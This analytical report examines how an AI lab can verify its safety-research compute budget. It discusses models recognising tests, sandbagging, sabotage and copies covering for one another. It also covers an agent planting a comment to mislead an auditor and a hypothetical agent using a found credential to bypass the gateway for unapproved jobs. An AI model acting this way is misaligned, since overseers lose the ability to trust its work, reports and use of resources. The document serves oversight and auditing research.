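Suppose a model completes each of the 297 scenarios once without sabotage. If it behaves the same way in real work, the lab can be 95 percent confident that it would sabotage no more than about 1 percent of similar tasks. If it recognizes 90 percent of the scenarios as tests and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 or so provide evidence about real work, and the limit rises to about 10 percent. If it recognizes all of them, the lab has learned nothing about its behavior in real work.

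AISI measures test recognition in two ways. It counts how often a model mentions that it might be in a test, and it asks the model to tell test transcripts from real ones. The count can miss a model that notices but doesn't write it down. The question may overstate recognition because it prompts the model to look for clues.

The two measures gave very different results for Mythos 5. It never mentioned a test in the unprompted scenarios, and did so only 1.3 percent of the time in the continuation test. But when AISI showed it pairs of transcripts, one from real use and one an artificial copy, it picked out the copy 84 percent of the time. Earlier models did so 60 to 78 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. Anthropic reports that another model from June, Claude Sonnet 5, voices suspicion of a test significantly more often than its predecessors.

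Models recognize some tests because the surroundings look fake, which testers can improve. When Souly and colleagues simulated everyday programming tasks, the best model could tell the simulation from real use only 62 percent of the time. The sabotage scenarios were still easy to recognize as tests because the tasks were unusually sensitive. Souly and colleagues argue that this may matter less than it seems, because if real work of the same kind looks just as much like a test, the model will be equally suspicious there and should behave the same way.

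That argument is a reason to use tests that resemble the agents' actual assignment. The agents in the running example are trying to change how a model deceives people, so they may suspect throughout the 14 days that they are being tested. The lab can mix in tasks with known answers, in the same format as the others, without telling the agents which ones they are.

Recognizing a test can also make a model perform worse. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that prompts designed to heighten a model's awareness of being tested increased deliberate underperformance. A poor score on an obvious test may therefore exaggerate how much the agent holds back in ordinary work.

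The evidence on newer models is thinner. Anthropic did not give AISI its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to test before releasing it in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says monitoring of its use inside the company found no sandbagging. It also says the model is among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which is weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

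UK AISI identified much of the covert behavior in its continuation test by comparing what the models wrote in their reasoning with what they handed in, so losing the ability to do this would be serious. In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

### From test questions to open-ended research

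*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates two kinds of sandbagging. A model may hide a dangerous ability on a test so that its developer releases it with fewer restrictions, or it may hold back on work that safety depends on, such as alignment research. In the second case, a person or a weaker model usually has to judge the work without an answer key. The lab with the 32 chips faces the second problem, but most of the detection rates above come from tests that have answer keys.

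Matched comparison works less well for whole research projects because each project supplies only one data point. Repeating the 50-and-50 comparison with full projects would take 3,200 chips for two weeks. A company with a million chips could spare that many, but people would have to judge 100 open-ended results, and expert auditors of finished research have done little better than chance.

Further training runs into a similar difficulty. The lab can't train the agent on model solutions to unsolved problems, because nobody can write them. It could instead reward the agent for good research, provided it can recognize good research, but if the agent never produces its best work, training can't reinforce it. The remaining option is to train on tasks with known answers and hope that the effort carries over to unsolved problems, which failed with Oak.

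Activation probes are attractive for research because they need no answer key while the agent works. But the lab must first calibrate them on examples of the agent working honestly. If it uses ordinary conversations, readings taken during research may differ only because research is a different activity. If it uses earlier research by the same agent, the agent may have been withholding effort then too, and the baseline would include that behavior.

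Programming may be the part of a project that agents find hardest to sandbag. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* describes models that wrote in their reasoning that they meant to underperform but still produced correct code. A lab can also test whether code runs and does what it should. It is much harder to check an agent's choice of which 20 methods to try, and an agent can choose badly while implementing every method perfectly.

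The most practical check on that choice is to have a capable model from another developer choose its own 20 methods. Running and testing them would take 1,600 GPU-hours, about 15 percent of the budget. If one of these methods clearly beats everything the first agents tried, and still does so on fresh questions, the lab has a better method whether or not the first agents held back. It also has a reason to test those agents further, although the second model may just have been more able or luckier. If both models fail, the problem may be hard, or both may have held back.

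## Who does the checking and what follows a discrepancy

Four groups could run the checks on the 32 chips: the project team that manages the agents, a separate team inside the lab, AI auditors, and outside evaluators.

| Checker | Access | Skill | Cost | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | All records, plus the reasons behind each change of plan | Knows the experiments best | A few hours a week | Weak, because a misspent budget reflects on its own management |
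| Separate internal team | All records, if managers agree | Knows the cluster but must learn the project | Salaries of a small permanent team | Moderate, because it still works for the company |
| AI auditors | Whatever the lab gives them | Read logs and code quickly but miss much sabotage | Mostly tokens | Depends on the model and on who writes its instructions |
| Outside evaluators | Whatever the company allows | Varies, and qualified people are scarce | Weeks of expert time | Strong, if the company neither pays them nor edits their findings |

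The project team should explain discrepancies, but someone else should judge the explanations, because a project lead who approved a careless program has a reason to call 600 untraced GPU-hours a logging fault. A separate internal team has less reason to do so, and it can catch an agent that takes chips from the safety project. If the chief executive took the chips, an internal team would be much less able to challenge the decision, so the company needs outside checkers for that case.

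Outside evaluators can test whether the internal team would notice a problem, without repeating all of that team's work. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises of this kind from 2026, in which one or two people spent three weeks trying to defeat the systems that monitor agents inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. To test the checks on a compute budget, an evaluator could arrange a mislabelled 40-GPU-hour job without warning the internal team, then see whether the team finds it.

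### When the auditor is the same model as the agents

The most convenient AI auditor is often the lab's own best model, which may also be the model behind the agents. In that case, the auditor may miss the same flaws in an experiment that the agents missed when designing it.

The Redwood study of sabotaged research provides weak evidence that copies of a model share blind spots. Two audits by Claude Fable 5.1 together earned 45 percent of the possible credit for identifying sabotage, compared with roughly 60 percent if their errors had been independent. Two people together earned 34 percent, compared with 39 percent if their errors had been independent. The evidence is weak because some sabotage is hard for everyone to find, which also makes findings overlap.

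Copies of a model might also cover for one another. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes continued sabotage that it appeared to have started, but it is unknown whether such a model would also overlook sabotage as an auditor. The auditor also reads text that the agents wrote, so an agent could try to mislead it, for example by leaving a comment in its code saying that a person approved the run. An agent built on the same model as the auditor may be better at guessing what would persuade it.

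A model from another developer is a better auditor. Sending research logs to a competitor's servers would expose confidential work, but the lab could run a downloadable model on its own machines and accept that it may be less capable. The auditor should see the code, data and hardware readings before the agents' explanations.

If the lab has to use the same model for the auditor and the agents, it can measure the bias by planting similar faults in that model's work and in a different model's work, then comparing how many the auditor catches. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the catch rate from 70 to 50 percent, at the usual significance level, the lab needs about 90 planted faults in each set. That is a lot of work for one project, but the lab can use the result for every project that the same model audits.

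### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best recent example of outside access is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. That comes to about 28 person-weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

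Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the data covered the performance of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and employee surveys. METR's own list, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also includes forecasts of a future model's metrics. But METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

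Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published account. In return, METR could disclose the existence of redactions and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

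Readers still learned METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They also learned that METR would not have been surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. They could examine part of the argument, because METR published its analysis of benchmark scores, which gives factors from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take that finding on trust because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

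METR was studying the pace of research, so its report would not show whether Anthropic had misspent a safety budget. Under the same terms, an evaluator who did study the budget could announce a shortfall but might have to withhold the job records behind it. The evaluator could avoid much of this problem by publishing how many jobs it sampled, how it drew them, and how many failed the check, none of which would help a competitor train a model.

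How much is redacted also seems to depend on the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies withheld anything important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

An evaluator that needs a company's permission to return has a reason to stay on good terms with it, but METR's record is reassuring. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey that provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's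 early warning threshold.

METR could make the second criticism because it had read the private version of the August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that in the private version Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded 2, although it thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close to 2 the speed-up might be.

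Outside access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents from 2026, including the theft of a key to public AI models. It believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but any evaluator that holds a lab's job records gives attackers another place to steal them from.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September to embed outside evaluators in AI companies to verify a slowdown. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the evaluators at Anthropic would have access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but it could not remove a finding for being unfavorable.

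Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that Amodei's view of the task was "extremely naive". Chiodo argues that evaluators need access to people more than to documents, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He also thinks evaluators who work and drink with the staff will find it hard to criticize them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus law professor, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Both distrust the right to redact, and Edwards expects the company to base its redactions on commercial and political interests.

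These objections apply less to checking a compute budget than to judging overall safety. An evaluator who has become friendly with the staff may soften a verdict on whether a model is dangerous, but would find it harder to misreport a count of GPU-hours that two other people can repeat. The company could also rotate evaluators between projects and let them choose which jobs to rerun. Classifying borderline jobs would still take judgment, so someone outside the building should review a sample of those decisions.

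An embedded evaluator can also get explanations that documents can't provide. For example, when a job has no parent in the log, the evaluator can ask the engineer who maintains the scheduler what usually causes that. Chiodo demands that an audit team match the development team role for role. This would be expensive for a whole company, but one project with 32 chips may need only a cluster engineer and a safety researcher.

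AI models may also behave differently for different people. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, gave models identical tasks under different user identities. Krywko reports that the effects were small on average, but with AI lab employees the models gave more cautious answers and reasoned longer and more critically. An evaluator who questions the agents from a staff account might therefore see unusually careful behavior. Chiodo would sample what models do when they don't expect anyone to look. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples don't help anyone anticipate new problems. His objection matters little for an audit of compute already spent, because the audit concerns what the agents have already done.

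### Claims precise enough to check

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, doubts that verification is the right job for outsiders at this stage. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies' claims about loss-of-control risk are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra would rather have outsiders investigate open questions and publish as much of their evidence as possible.

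Publication would let rival companies copy practices that work and let scientists with no stake in a company join the debate. It would also let readers judge the evaluators, so a company could not easily get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra concedes that full transparency is impossible. METR's report on the July incident at OpenAI included an appendix on methods but not the prompts or code the investigators used.

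Lifland argues that almost any rule on AI development needs audited compute disclosures, because a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on chips that nobody monitors. He considers publication desirable but less essential than the audit.

Both positions are reasonable for a safety compute budget, because some claims about it are much more precise than others. An auditor can verify that the agents used 10,200 GPU-hours on listed jobs. The claim that the agents worked with full effort is much closer to the kind Cotra has in mind, and a simple pass would hide how weak the available tests are. For that claim, the auditor should publish the test results and let readers draw their own conclusions.

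### What the rules would reveal

None of the main American rules sets a minimum share of compute for safety research or requires companies to publish the share they use for it, so these rules could reveal misused compute only indirectly.

On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes. Under this arrangement, the company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor assesses them independently, and a board committee receives the reports.

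This structure would suit a compute budget well, but the accord applies it to controls for cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter systems in unintended ways. The last category would cover an agent that broke into a cluster to get more chips, but not a manager who moved chips from safety work to a product team. The auditor might catch the manager's move if the company listed its compute ledger among its controls, but the accord doesn't require this.

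The accord is also voluntary. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, quote a line that allows for the steps to become law later. In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

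California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has more legal weight. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage those risks or whether they comply with the framework. A company that wrote a safety compute budget into its framework would therefore take a legal risk by misreporting it, but a company could leave the budget out and spend it on something else without breaking the framework.

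SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. An agent that deliberately mislabelled jobs might meet that definition if the deception was serious enough, but a discrepancy caused by an idle cluster or a manager's decision would not.

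New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The shorter deadline helps only if misuse of compute counts as an incident.

The Illinois law, SB 315, is more promising because it will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. If the auditor measures a company against its own published framework, the audit could reveal that the company misspent a budget promised in that framework. It would be much less likely to reveal misspending of a budget announced only in a blog post, as OpenAI's was in 2023.

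### From a discrepancy to a corrected figure

A lab should decide what to do about discrepancies before it finds one, and the separate internal team should be in charge.

1. Preserve the records. Copy the job logs, hardware readings, checkpoints and agents' transcripts to storage that neither the agents nor the project team can edit, and stop any automatic deletion.
2. Rule out logging faults, such as clocks that disagree, missing fields and jobs that the system counted twice.
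3. Trace the jobs through their code, data, starting models, credentials and outputs.
4. Suspend credentials if an agent could cause more harm or alter evidence. In an emergency, this comes first.
5. Rerun any work that the affected jobs or agents could have corrupted.
6. Correct the reported share, and publish the old figure and the reason for the change beside the new one.

The internal team should copy the records before it asks an agent for an explanation, because the agent may tamper with them. In October, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up misbehavior and that labs should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical. The team also needs a deadline, perhaps ten working days, after which any hours that nobody has explained count as unexplained in the published figures, not as safety research.

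In the running example, suppose the 600 untraced GPU-hours belong to 15 jobs that each ran on eight chips for five hours. The internal team copies the records and compares the gateway's log with the fingerprints the security team stored every hour. Nobody has altered the log, and the clocks agree.

The cause could be a labelling fault. All 15 jobs have the same code, data and starting models as approved pilot runs, and their times match crashes listed in the output of agent 3's managing program. That program recorded its own job number in each run's parent-job field only when the run finished. These runs crashed an hour before the end, so the field stayed empty. The team reruns a 15-minute segment of each job, using a total of 30 GPU-hours, and the results match the originals.

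If the assignment lets jobs inherit approval from the job that started them, every allocated hour can now be traced to an approved job. The team suspends no credentials and moves the 600 GPU-hours to the line for crashed runs. Assigned work remains at 10,200 GPU-hours, or 94.9 percent of the reservation. The program should record the parent job's number at launch, and the team can test the repair by crashing a small job on purpose. Someone should also find out why 15 runs failed so close to the end.

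Now suppose the same 15 jobs were a diversion. Their data fingerprint matches a collection of programming problems that the assignment does not permit. Agent 3 launched them using a credential it had found on one of the machines, which let it reach the scheduler without going through the gateway. The trained models are on a product team's server, and the transcripts show that one of that team's engineers asked for help. The lab can establish this without deciding why the agent agreed to help.

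The team cancels the stray credential and suspends agent 3's own credential. The other agents can continue, because stopping all 32 chips for a day would waste more GPU-hours than the diversion did. The lab also has to deal with the engineer, since suspending one agent won't stop a person from asking another agent.

The 15 jobs contributed nothing to the safety research, so nobody needs to rerun them. But agent 3 also launched job 0147, a long comparison run of method B. If method B performed better in the comparison, the lab should have another agent repeat one of method B's long runs and the test, which together would take 416 GPU-hours. The lab should then also examine all of agent 3's other jobs instead of a sample.

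The correction lowers assigned work from 10,200 to 9,600 GPU-hours, or from 94.9 to 89.3 percent of the reservation. If the company promised the whole reservation to safety research, it should also give the project another 600 GPU-hours. In a company with a million chips, this correction would be too small to change the published safety share, but agents on other projects may have found the same credential. If 5.9 percent of all the hours that the company counted as safety research had also gone to other work, a reported share of 4 percent should have been about 3.8 percent. The internal team should therefore search every project's records for that credential before it closes the case.
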